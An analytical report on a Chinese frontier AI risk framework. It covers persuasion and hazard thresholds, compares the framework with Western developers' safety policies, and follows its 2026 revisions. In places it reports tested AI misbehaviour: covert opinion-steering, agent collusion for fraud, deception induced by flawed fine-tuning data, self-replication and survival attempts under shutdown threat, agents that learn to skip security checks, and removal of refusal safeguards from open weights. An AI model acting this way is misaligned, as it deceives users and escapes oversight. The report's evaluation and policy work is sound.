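To test this, the researchers recruited 8,913 people. Each discussed three topics, chosen at random from a list of nine that included nuclear energy, a ban on disposable plastic, and the use of AI in court decisions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, talked to a model for more than five turns, then rated it again. The researchers had told the model to pose as a helpful assistant while steering the person towards a chosen position, usually to reverse their opinion. They report using ten models, but their results table has nine.

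They then calculated a shift value, which is the final rating minus the initial one for people who started at 5 or below, and the initial rating minus the final one for people who started at 6 or above. A positive value means the person moved in the direction the model was pushing. The success rate is the share of conversations with a positive shift, and the safety score is 1 minus the success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate, 63.1 per cent, for a safety score of about 0.37. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) had the lowest, 41.1 per cent, for a safety score of about 0.59. People moved in the opposite direction in about 28 per cent of conversations with Qwen, compared with about 15 per cent with Claude.

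The definition of success isn't quite clear. Someone who moves from 3 to 5 on a ban on disposable plastic has a positive shift but still opposes the ban. Chen and colleagues also describe success as a final vote that matches the intended direction, which could mean that the person has to change sides.

The published averages suggest that the researchers required more than a positive shift, or that they left some conversations out of the average. The Qwen model's average shift was 1.83 points. If 59 per cent of its conversations produced no shift or a negative one, the other 41 per cent would have to average at least 4.5 points to produce that figure. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would then be at least 2.2, but the researchers report 1.42. Another laboratory would need to know which explanation is right before it could repeat the test.

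The next step is to compare the scores with a yellow line. Chen and colleagues explain the yellow zone by the models' "effective influence on humans", but their account of the human experiment doesn't give a success rate at which a model enters it. If the human experiment alone decided the zone, a line at 40 per cent would put all nine models in it, a line at 45 per cent seven, a line at 50 per cent four, and a line at 60 per cent only Claude Sonnet 4.

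It's also hard to say whether 63 per cent is alarming. The experiment, as Chen and colleagues describe it, had no comparison group of people who talked to a human campaigner or read a leaflet. Without one, a developer can't tell whether the model is unusually persuasive or whether many people move a point or two after any friendly discussion. Participants gave their final rating at the end of the conversation, but the harm in the threat scenario involves the public as a whole over a much longer time. The result doesn't show whether the participants' new opinions lasted.

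Whatever the line is, a model above it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The chatbot's developer might block instructions to hide a persuasive purpose, watch for accounts that use the same political script on thousands of people, or refuse to supply political campaigns. The developer could still sell the model, and would have to suspend deployment or development only after a red-zone result.

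### Where the numbers come from

Chen and colleagues do give figures for biological and chemical risks, though these depend on a good deal of judgement. The simplest is the yellow line for help with laboratory procedures, which they set at the level of human experts. On two tests of finding errors in biological protocols, experts got 38.4 and 79.0 per cent of the answers right. Their error rates were therefore 61.6 and 21.0 per cent, and the yellow line is the average of these, 41.3 per cent. A model with a lower average error rate is better at the task than the experts.

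The line is set there because a person with moderate skills who wants to make a biological weapon may fail when an experiment goes wrong and they don't know why. A model that troubleshoots as well as an expert could remove that obstacle. The figure is an average, so a model could score below the experts on one test and make up for it on the other.

The yellow line for hazardous chemical knowledge, 51.3 per cent, is the average of five safety scores. For three of them, the researchers subtract the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous chemicals from 100 per cent, so a model that knows less scores higher. The other two are the rates at which the model refuses harmful requests. To set the line, the researchers use the experts' accuracy of 43.3 per cent on one knowledge test, which gives a safety score of 56.7. They assume expert accuracy of 80 per cent on the other two knowledge tests,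 which gives 20 each, and require a refusal rate of 80 per cent on both refusal tests.

Only one of these five numbers is a measured expert result. Chen and colleagues describe the 80 per cent for expert knowledge as a preliminary setting, and they give no measurement to support the 80 per cent for refusals. If they had required models to refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests, the line would have been 55.3 instead of 51.3, so the method is less precise than the decimal point suggests.

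Another problem with adding refusals to ignorance is that models with different risks can get similar scores. An ignorant model that gets 30 per cent of the answers right on each knowledge test and refuses 30 per cent of harmful requests has a safety score of 54. A knowledgeable model that gets 80 per cent right and refuses every harmful request scores 52. Both are just on the safe side of the line, but the ignorant model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal, while the knowledgeable one is safe only as long as its refusals hold. If someone found a way to bypass them completely, its score would fall to 12.

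A developer would learn more from separate lines for what the model knows and how well its safeguards work. One of the researchers' charts comes close to this by plotting hazardous knowledge against refusals, but the yellow line they recommend depends on the combined score.

It's also uncertain how well the knowledge tests predict real danger. All the models scored above the expert baseline of 60.5 per cent on WMDP-Biology, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, so that part of the yellow line doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a range of models gave people no significant advantage over a control group with only the internet, even though GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, answered 60 to 75 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly. On this evidence, a line at the experts' test score would be too strict.

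Other evidence in the report suggests it might be too lax. The researchers made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities, though a determined attacker would, and they had no access to some of the more hazardous private test sets. They didn't assess models that operate specialised biological software or carry out biological research by themselves. They also suspect that, with better prompting, some models may already have passed the yellow line for laboratory procedures.

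Developers will be tempted to ignore an early warning that nearly every model sets off, though oversensitivity can be reasonable because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. Chen and colleagues accept that their figures are only a preliminary reference and that useful thresholds would need detailed threat modelling. They warn that the thresholds could be out of date within months. By February 2026 the laboratory had moved on to version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

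Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues based the recommended thresholds on their own evaluation, so they already knew the models' scores. They may not have adjusted the thresholds to fit the scores, but a reader can't rule it out. A company in the same position would have a commercial reason to do so, which is why a frontier safety policy is supposed to come before the test. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that yellow lines would need a scientific consensus on the risks and on where the boundaries should be. The companion report has proposals for both but no claim that other scientists have agreed to them.

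### Who decides the zone

The zone rules set the response to each result but leave the developer a lot of freedom in how it reaches that result. A developer applying the framework to its own model chooses the threat scenarios and tests, draws the yellow line and interprets the score. It also loses money if the result is yellow or red. In the persuasion experiment, moving the yellow line from 45 to 50 per cent would take three of the nine models out of the yellow zone, and a developer could defend either figure.

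Outside assessors would have less reason than developers to favour a low-risk result, but they would also know less about the models. Chen and colleagues could reach the five proprietary models only through the companies' public interfaces. In the human persuasion experiment, they ran both Claude models without the extended reasoning mode, which may have affected the results. A developer can test its model in every mode, with and without safeguards. It would probably be best for the developer to give outside testers full access and publish the result whatever it is.

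The red-zone rule tells a developer to suspend "development and/or deployment" but doesn't make clear which. For persuasion, holding back the release would usually be enough, since a model that talks only to its developer's staff can't influence the public. A model that can copy itself to other machines, however, could be dangerous on the company's own computers before any customer has used it. A sensible developer would choose the suspension that fits the risk, but the rule as written also lets a developer suspend only deployment every time. The suspension lasts until the risks are "adequately mitigated", which is also a matter of judgment.

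The framework has no zone for models whose risk level is uncertain. For biological and chemical risks, Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and they thought a firmer answer would take more detailed work. A cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow until it knew more, but another might treat it as green because nobody had shown otherwise. The researchers mention that Anthropic had recently put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 partly as a precaution. The same approach would make sense under the framework, since a yellow line that applied only after conclusive proof would give little early warning.

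### Why collusion has no zone

In the collusion test, groups of AI agents used tricks such as impersonation to get money or sensitive information from their targets. Collusion was the only one of the seven areas to which Chen and colleagues did not assign a zone, because they thought comparing a model's capability with its risk could not determine one.

They are right that a zone for a single model doesn't fit this danger well. Suppose one company uses a model to run a single assistant that answers customers' emails, while another uses the same model to run five hundred agents that can message each other and open accounts on a payment site. The model would get the same capability score in both cases, but the risk of organised fraud is much higher at the second company. That risk also depends on how quickly the payment site notices suspicious accounts.

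E-T-C analysis could deal with part of this. The number of agents, the links between them and the payment site's defences could all count as part of the deployment environment, so a developer could set one yellow line for a single assistant and another for a large group of agents. The threat source is harder to specify. For systemic risks, AI45Lab defines it as a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions, and no developer can fix that by changing its own model.

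The usual responses might not work either. If one developer suspended its model, the fraudsters could switch to another company's, or could already be using several models together. The payment site, the police and the banks may be better placed to prevent the harm, but the framework is a guideline for developers.

Leaving the zone blank was therefore more honest than giving a colour that meant little, but it creates a gap in the guidance. Chen and colleagues found that safety scores for collusion had gradually declined in newly released models, as they had for cyber offence and persuasion. A developer can run the fraud test on its next model and compare the score with those of earlier models, but it will have no yellow line to measure against and no agreed response if the model does badly.

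## How outside analysts compared it with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Few people outside the two partner organisations wrote about the framework itself. In the months after July 2025, analysts discussed the companion report's test results or Chinese AI safety in general, and some mentioned the framework in passing. None of those discussed below compared it point by point with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, described it as "resembling frontier AI safety frameworks globally" but didn't say which features were similar.

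### Reactions from July 2025 onwards

Six days after the companion report came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed it in his newsletter about AI research. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, called it a thorough assessment and wrote that its findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". In both countries, he wrote, models had become good enough to pose real risks in biology and chemistry, and they were showing early signs of deception, self-replication and the ability to do AI research. He also wrote that models that reason at length were more capable and less safe.

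Clark had no obvious reason to flatter the laboratory, whose researchers had just found an Anthropic model the most persuasive of those they tested on people. But he compared findings, and two developers who find the same dangers in a model can still disagree about whether to release it. He also went a little beyond the results, since some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication but none did for AI research.

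In the headline of his newsletter issue, Clark claimed that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". Two days later, Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in the project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that Western analysts were too quick to see convergence, because the Chinese authorities put political security first when they talk about AI safety.

Colville's main evidence was a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the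 government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some programmes but added government-sponsored ones.

The DeepSeek model was the 28 May version of R1, which Chen and colleagues had also tested. They considered a model safe if it wouldn't deceive its operators, copy itself or help with a weapon. None of their seven areas concerns political content, and Colville doesn't discuss the framework, so his evidence doesn't contradict what Clark wrote about the laboratory's findings. It does undermine the headline, which attributes one institute's concerns to a whole country.

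Colville also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to shape public opinion, a risk relevant to the framework's persuasion area. Chen and colleagues were concerned with people who use a persuasive model for sensitive political purposes. Their wording could cover a government, but a state-backed laboratory would find it very difficult to name its own government as the threat source.

Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest gave the fullest independent judgement in AI Frontiers in October 2025. They called the framework and its test results "a significant step forward" for the evaluation of AI risks in China, where researchers had previously done little on dangers such as strategic deception or the spread of biological and chemical weapons. They also noted that the laboratory had used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. But they judged Chinese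 work "far more nascent" than American and British research on alignment, safeguards and evaluations, and warned against mistaking relative progress for a high level of concern or action.

That verdict is about the maturity of a national research field. A young field can produce a detailed text by borrowing from an older one, so the verdict doesn't establish whether version 1.0 is weaker than Anthropic's policy. Elmgren and colleagues also cite Clark's newsletter as evidence of convergence, so their assessment doesn't independently confirm his view.

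Two days after that article, Sheehan and Singer (2025) similarly concluded in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind that of the United States. Singer worked on both articles, so the agreement is unsurprising. The Carnegie article is about the second version of TC260's framework, not the laboratory's. Sheehan and Singer expected TC260's guidance to turn into technical standards quickly, as its first version had begun to do within four months. This may be why policy analysts pay more attention to TC260's framework than to the laboratory's.

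*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, also uses the TC260 document. The proposal matches the document's concerns about weapons engineering and "rogue replication", meaning AI systems that copy themselves without permission, with the two kinds of dangerous capability in Anthropic's policy, help with weapons and autonomous AI research. Autonomous research is worrying partly because a model would need research skills to replicate in this way. The proposal concludes that China could require every frontier company to publish a policy like Anthropic's. The laboratory's framework would have been an even closer match to that policy, since it has separate areas for biological and chemical risks, self-replication and AI research.

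### The partners' own account

In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, called the framework "the first comprehensive framework for managing the critical risk" from general-purpose models. The episode notes contain the narrower claim that it was China's first. Tse's broader claim is hard to defend, because American companies had already published several such documents, though he may have been speaking loosely.

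According to the interview, before Tse founded Concordia AI he was a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and presented his work at Google DeepMind's offices in London. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Although neither company had a frontier safety policy until years later, this experience helps to explain why a Chinese guideline looks familiar to readers of American and British ones.

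The podcast's host came away believing that Chinese and American researchers were developing "broadly similar defense in depth solutions", meaning several layers of safeguards in case one fails. He relied largely on Tse's account and admitted that he had never been to China. After a later trip there, he called the AI-45° Law the organising idea in Chinese AI safety in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Sheehan and Singer think that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. Both accounts could be right, since the host was describing researchers while Sheehan and Singer were describing regulators.

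The host also compared models, citing Concordia AI's monitoring website, which plots capability against safety for 47 models, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research organisation that tests how easily people can break through a model's safeguards. Both found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, followed by Google's and xAI's, then Chinese models. This ranking doesn't measure the quality of anyone's framework, because a company can have a robust model and a vague policy, or the reverse.

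Zhou Bowen has made the strongest claim about the work's reception. An entry on his Tsinghua University page, dated August 2026, describes the companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions". The entry doesn't name the institutions or explain what adoption involved. The documented borrowing was by the laboratory, which used the British institute's software in its tests.

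Some of the independent analysts also have ties to the partners. During the 2025 conference, Concordia AI ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, among others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also has authors from both Concordia AI and the Oxford group. Such ties are normal in a small field, and the judgement "far more nascent" was not flattering. Still, few reviewers were fully detached.

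### Why the surveys leave it out

In December 2025 METR listed twelve organisations with frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Shanghai AI Laboratory is not on the list. METR's March 2025 edition had the same twelve names, and the partners published version 1.0 of their framework between the two editions.

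The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also from December, gave Anthropic the best grade in every area, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind next. It covers eight companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not Shanghai AI Laboratory.

These organisations probably didn't leave the framework out because they thought it was poor, since METR's list includes weak documents. METR finds only four of its nine elements in Cohere's policy. The policy has measures to secure the model's weights, safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a promise to update the policy, but no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development. Version 1.0 of the framework has four elements even without counting its governance stage, namely thresholds, safeguards for deployment, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development.

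Scope is a better explanation for the laboratory's omission. METR defines frontier safety policies as protocols that leading AI companies adopt for their own models, whereas the laboratory is a research institute that wrote a guideline for developers in general. The Future of Life Institute's index did not exclude companies for being Chinese or for lacking a policy. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), one of the index's detailed tables, covers eight companies and names policies for five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), but the institute also graded DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

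The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards on risk management. It covers these five because they were among the oldest and most established, and notes that the selection is "not intended as an assessment of quality". The laboratory's framework, then three months old, would have been an interesting sixth case because it already combines the thresholds of company policies with the stages of a general risk management standard.

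Scope doesn't explain every omission, though. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (June 2026) examines how concerns about a model's capabilities pass through thresholds, tests and internal review before the company discloses some of them to the public. Its abstract names the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also the Seoul commitments and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, which is meant for organisations in general. A survey that covers NIST's framework could also have covered the laboratory's, so the likelier reason for the omission is that Western authors mostly compare Western documents.

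None of these surveys grades version 1.0, but that is not evidence for or against its quality. The Future of Life Institute could have applied its method to the framework without much change, because its tables on safety frameworks cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment and risk governance, which closely match the framework's stages.

### The four documents side by side

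The comparison below is this report's own, not an outside analyst's. It draws on the companies' wording, much of it as quoted by METR, and on the accounts of version 1.0 by Concordia AI, AI45Lab and Chen and colleagues. Anthropic's version 2.2 (14 May 2025) and OpenAI's version 2 (15 April 2025) were both current when the partners released the framework. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 came out two months later, on 22 September.

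| | Framework, version 1.0 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, collusion; accidents as a wider category | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyber operations | Biological and chemical risks; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
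| Type of threshold | Red lines, with yellow lines as warnings | Capabilities described in words | "High" and "Critical" capabilities described in words | "Critical Capability Levels" described in words |
| Security of model weights | No security level in the zone rules | Stronger protection as capability grows | Security controls during development for "High" models | Stronger protection as capability grows |
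| Conditions for stopping | Suspend development, deployment or both in the red zone | Conditions for halting both | No release at "High" without safeguards; no development at "Critical" without them | Conditions for halting both |
| Outside review | Part of the governance stage | Internal and external oversight | Internal and external oversight | Internal and external oversight |
| Who must act | Any developer that adopts it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

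The framework covers more dangers than any of the three companies' policies. METR lists neither collusion between AI agents nor accidents in critical infrastructure as a threat covered by any of the twelve policies it reviewed. It lists persuasion for two of them, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, in 2023, but dropped it from version 2.

The Shanghai framework's longer list of risks can exaggerate how much it differs from OpenAI's. Chen and colleagues assigned no zone for collusion and ran no tests for accidents, so the framework is least useful in the areas where it is most original. OpenAI's short list also leaves out the research categories in Version 2 of its own framework, such as self-replication and deliberate underperformance in tests, which the company studies without setting thresholds.

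On weapons, version 1.0 of the framework covers only biological and chemical risks, as does OpenAI's main list, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include nuclear and radiological weapons. The companies' lists are open to interpretation. METR counts three areas for Anthropic, while *Emergency Response Measures* counts two because it leaves out cyber operations. It probably does so because Anthropic had promised to study that danger but had not set a formal threshold for it.

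The companies define their thresholds by what a person could do with the model's help. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. OpenAI's "High" threshold is similar, and covers models that would give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much more harm people with low to medium resources could do than in a world without generative AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold too, which Anthropic sets at substantial help to a state's weapons programme.

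Chen and colleagues set numerical yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks while most other companies don't, so on this point the laboratory is closer to xAI and Magic than to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Under the companion report's figures, a model that finds errors in laboratory protocols better than experts do reaches the yellow line, and anyone with the test questions can check the result. But the score doesn't show whether the model would help a beginner more than a search engine would. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds address that directly. To apply them, however, a company has to run trials with people or rely on its experts' judgement, and outsiders then have to trust the company.

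The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) assesses company policies against a neutral standard, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for clear, measurable thresholds and at least one level that the model hasn't yet reached. The laboratory's recommended yellow lines for biology and chemistry are measurable, unlike a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance". But many models had already reached or come close to those lines, and the red line beyond them, which matters most, has no numerical threshold.

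Thresholds based on how much extra help a model gives depend on the baseline used for comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by GovAI, the research centre where Tse was once an affiliate, lists six companies whose safety frameworks indicate that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. GovAI regards comparison with a baseline as often appropriate because it isolates how much risk a new model adds.

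Comparing each new model only with the best one already on the market can hide a large total increase. Suppose 20 in 100 beginners complete a difficult laboratory task with a textbook, and 30 do so with the best model available. A company then releases a model with which 33 succeed, which is 13 more than with the textbook but only three more than with its rival's model. If this company and four others each add three in turn, 45 beginners will succeed with the last model, more than twice as many as with the textbook.

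OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents this if the company sticks to it. The companion report's yellow line for laboratory procedures also prevents it, because the experts' error rate doesn't change when other developers release models.

**Security of model weights.** METR found measures to protect weights in eleven of the twelve policies it reviewed. These measures matter because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model anywhere. OpenAI requires security controls while a "High" model is still in development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the European code likewise calls for adequate protection throughout a model's life. The framework calls for stronger safeguards in the yellow zone but doesn't specify how well a developer must guard the weights. This is one of the clearest gaps between the framework and the three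 companies' policies, although protection against theft matters little for a developer that releases its weights openly.

The framework's red zone looks stricter about stopping work than OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI won't release a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and at "Critical" it applies the same condition to development. A company that had its safeguards ready in advance could therefore reach "Critical" without stopping work. In the red zone, the developer suspends work first and resumes once it has adequately reduced the risk.

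The difference may be smaller in practice. Some of the companion report's safety scores count refusals, so a developer using the same scoring could keep a very capable model out of the red zone by making it refuse more often. OpenAI bases its thresholds on capability alone and considers safeguards separately.

All three companies intend to have internal and external oversight, though METR's summary describes their plans for third parties as intentions to explore. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, so it is clear who is responsible if one is flawed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) uses a similar test from the European code, which expects a company to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation.

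Version 1.0 is a guideline for a whole class of developers, so it can't name a particular developer's committee. It can recommend that a developer create one and invite outside scrutiny, but each developer decides who sits on it and what they see.

In July 2025, the framework was broader than the three companies' policies and about as strict in its rule for the worst cases, and its companion report used numbers more often. The framework was weaker on protecting model weights and on accountability.

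### Revisions after July 2025

Google DeepMind's September revision brought its policy closer to the Shanghai framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. When the partners published version 1.0 two months earlier, none of the three companies had a threshold for persuasion. There is no sign that Google DeepMind took the idea from Shanghai, and NVIDIA's policy already included it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reorganised the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The news outlet Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

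This makes the duty to stop depend partly on how far behind rivals are. Suppose Anthropic has a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards. If its nearest rival is a year behind, Anthropic can pause to improve the safeguards without losing its lead. If the rival is a week behind, the new policy allows Anthropic to continue, though the model is just as dangerous. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little when another will soon release something equally dangerous with worse safeguards. The argument against it is that the duty to stop lapses when competition is fiercest, and every company can reason the same way about the others.

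As Chen and colleagues describe it, the framework's red zone requires a suspension regardless of what a developer's competitors are doing. This has made the rule stricter on paper than Anthropic's since February 2026. That is a reversal from 2024, when Yang and colleagues presented their yellow and red lines as an extension of Anthropic's policy.

But the rule has never been tested in a hard case, since no model in the companion report crossed a red line. Anthropic worked under a public promise for more than two years, then decided it couldn't keep that promise in a race with other developers. A commercial developer that adopted the framework would face the same pressure.

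Since the comparison above, OpenAI has also added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, and Samadi examines both. Google DeepMind published a further revision of its framework in April 2026. Any comparison of the four documents therefore needs a date, including the analysts' 2025 verdicts. For example, Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force when Elmgren and colleagues judged Chinese work to be far behind.

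## The 2026 revisions and the problem of open-weight models

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026, a year after the first version. The laboratory had updated its tests in February under the label F1.5, which is easy to mistake for a new edition of the framework. Many of the safeguards in version 2.0 work only while a developer controls its model, and developers give up that control when they let anyone download the model, as many in China do. In November 2026, Concordia AI and one of those developers, Z.AI, published a guide intended to address this problem.

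### New tests in February 2026

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is dated 15 February 2026. The laboratory tested 13 models, down from 18 the year before, and again left out its own. Testing ended on 31 January. The models include OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Seven of the 13 are open-weight.

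The researchers updated five of the seven areas of risk but not biological and chemical risks or collusion. The update gave no newer figures for the biological and chemical yellow lines, which Chen and colleagues had expected to become outdated quickly.

| Area | What the researchers added | What they found or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 17 complex attack scenarios, for 32 test environments in all | A method in which AI attackers and defenders take turns, to find and repair weaknesses |
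| Persuasion and manipulation | Newer models that try to persuade other models | Training that reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62.36 per cent |
| Strategic deception | Tests of models after training on flawed data | Dishonesty across subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of the data was flawed |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents that build up their own memories and tools | Safety reminders gave only superficial protection |
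| Self-replication | A scenario with limited resources and the threat of being shut down | Dangerous failures in how models gather resources and try to survive |

The biggest addition is the work on safeguards, part of the framework's mitigation stage. The persuasion result is easy to overrate, though. The 62.36 per cent figure is the best case and comes from conversations between models. The researchers describe the training as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests that it makes a model harder to persuade. That could protect an AI purchasing agent from a manipulative sales agent, but it wouldn't protect voters from a manipulative chatbot, the sort of harm that worried Chen and colleagues in 2025.

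In the cyber tests, models with stronger general reasoning did better in hacking contests, and they solved easy and medium tasks quickly. They failed at tasks that required long planning and usually couldn't correct a failed first attempt. Those limits applied to models available in January 2026 and may not last. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported a warning by leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

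The deception result matters most for models that other people modify. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If a model can become dishonest in unrelated subjects when 1 to 5 per cent of those examples are flawed, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its customer records could cause the problem by accident with one bad record in fifty. Reducing the share of flawed examples improved honesty only slightly.

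The new tests of AI research also cover more than the 2025 test, which looked for models that secretly pursue a different objective. The researchers now study what they call "misevolution". For example, an agent might record that skipping a security check finished a job sooner, and skip the check from then on. They also observed OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on Moltbook, a social platform where such agents interact. They concluded that time spent there "may not lead to degradation of safety performance".

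They give four reasons for the update: models had become better at reasoning and coding, agents had begun to act on their own, researchers had identified new kinds of risk, and open-weight models had spread. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. For the first reason, they cite METR's estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every seven months. METR (2026) had already estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which would have strengthened their case for frequent testing.

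The laboratory has also released software for this kind of testing. AI45Lab lists DeepSight, which combines two tools. DeepSafe tests a model on more than 25 datasets and includes benchmarks from the laboratory's risk reports. DeepScan helps diagnose problems by running checks that the user configures and summarizing the results. A small firm that has modified a downloaded model could use these tools to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

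None of this changed the framework itself. AI45Lab calls F1.5 an incremental update and a safety report that builds on F1.0. In April 2026 the laboratory's version history contained no revised text of the framework, and there is no sign of a framework version between 1.0 and 2.0.

### Version 2.0

Tse and colleagues, who wrote the November guide, date version 2.0 to July 2026 and cite an English edition on Concordia AI's website. The file's URL suggests that Concordia AI uploaded it in August, perhaps some weeks after the release.

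The partners may have released it at a forum on the safety of frontier AI and agents in Shanghai on 19 July, during that year's World AI Conference. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describes the forum as Concordia's own and summarises remarks by Zhou Bowen, Yoshua Bengio and others. Wang and Gao (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* ("Several AI safety governance results released together in Shanghai"), reported for the state broadcaster CCTV that the organisers had presented five results there. They included technical tools, grading standards, emergency plans and an industry survey, but Wang and Gao didn't name any of them.

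One was probably the second version of Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it launched at the conference on the same day. A framework that sorts models into zones would fit the description "grading standards", and one of the forum's three themes was the management of frontier AI risks. The forum is therefore the most likely place of release, but the evidence is circumstantial.

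The revision kept the basic design. Tse and colleagues describe the same six stages and three zones, and red and yellow lines with the same meaning. They still refer to misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks.

The areas with red lines look different in version 2.0. Tse and colleagues list them as cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The partners seem to have combined version 1.0's separate red lines for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research under loss of control. Collusion isn't on the new list. If the partners dropped its red line, they removed the only area to which Chen and colleagues couldn't assign a zone, though the danger from groups of cooperating agents remains.

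Tse and colleagues also name the main safeguards for a model in the yellow zone of version 2.0. The developer checks who its customers are, filters the model's inputs and outputs, and oversees where and how people deploy it. For internal governance, version 2.0 provides for risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility.

The guide doesn't explain why the partners revised the framework. The laboratory's four reasons for updating its tests five months earlier would apply equally well to the framework. Concordia AI also reported in August that the risk indices from its monitoring had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

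### What fails when anyone can download the model

The framework's zone rules assume that a developer can monitor a model, control its deployment and suspend it. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can do all three. If it finds a customer using the model to plan break-ins, it can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model the same day.

A developer that has published the weights probably won't know about the break-ins, because the model is running on the attacker's computers. The developer can release a corrected version, but the attacker has no reason to install it. Suspending work on the next model does nothing about the current one. Tse and colleagues concede this and say that all three yellow-zone safeguards they name depend on the developer controlling the interface between users and the model.

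The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Bengio and other scientists, reached the same conclusion in a passage that China Daily quoted. Open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", and people can more easily remove their safeguards and use them without being monitored.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the one safeguard that remains when someone downloads the weights, but it is fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid this training, and the attacker could prompt the model to write those examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

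The attacker needn't be skilled, either, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else. Larger models are harder to run, which limits misuse somewhat. At one byte per parameter, Google's Gemma 3, one of the models in the February tests, takes up 27 gigabytes of memory, which a powerful desktop computer can hold. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 2,800 gigabytes. The risk from the largest models is therefore concentrated among well-funded groups, as Tse and colleagues say, until somebody offers a copy without safeguards as an online service.

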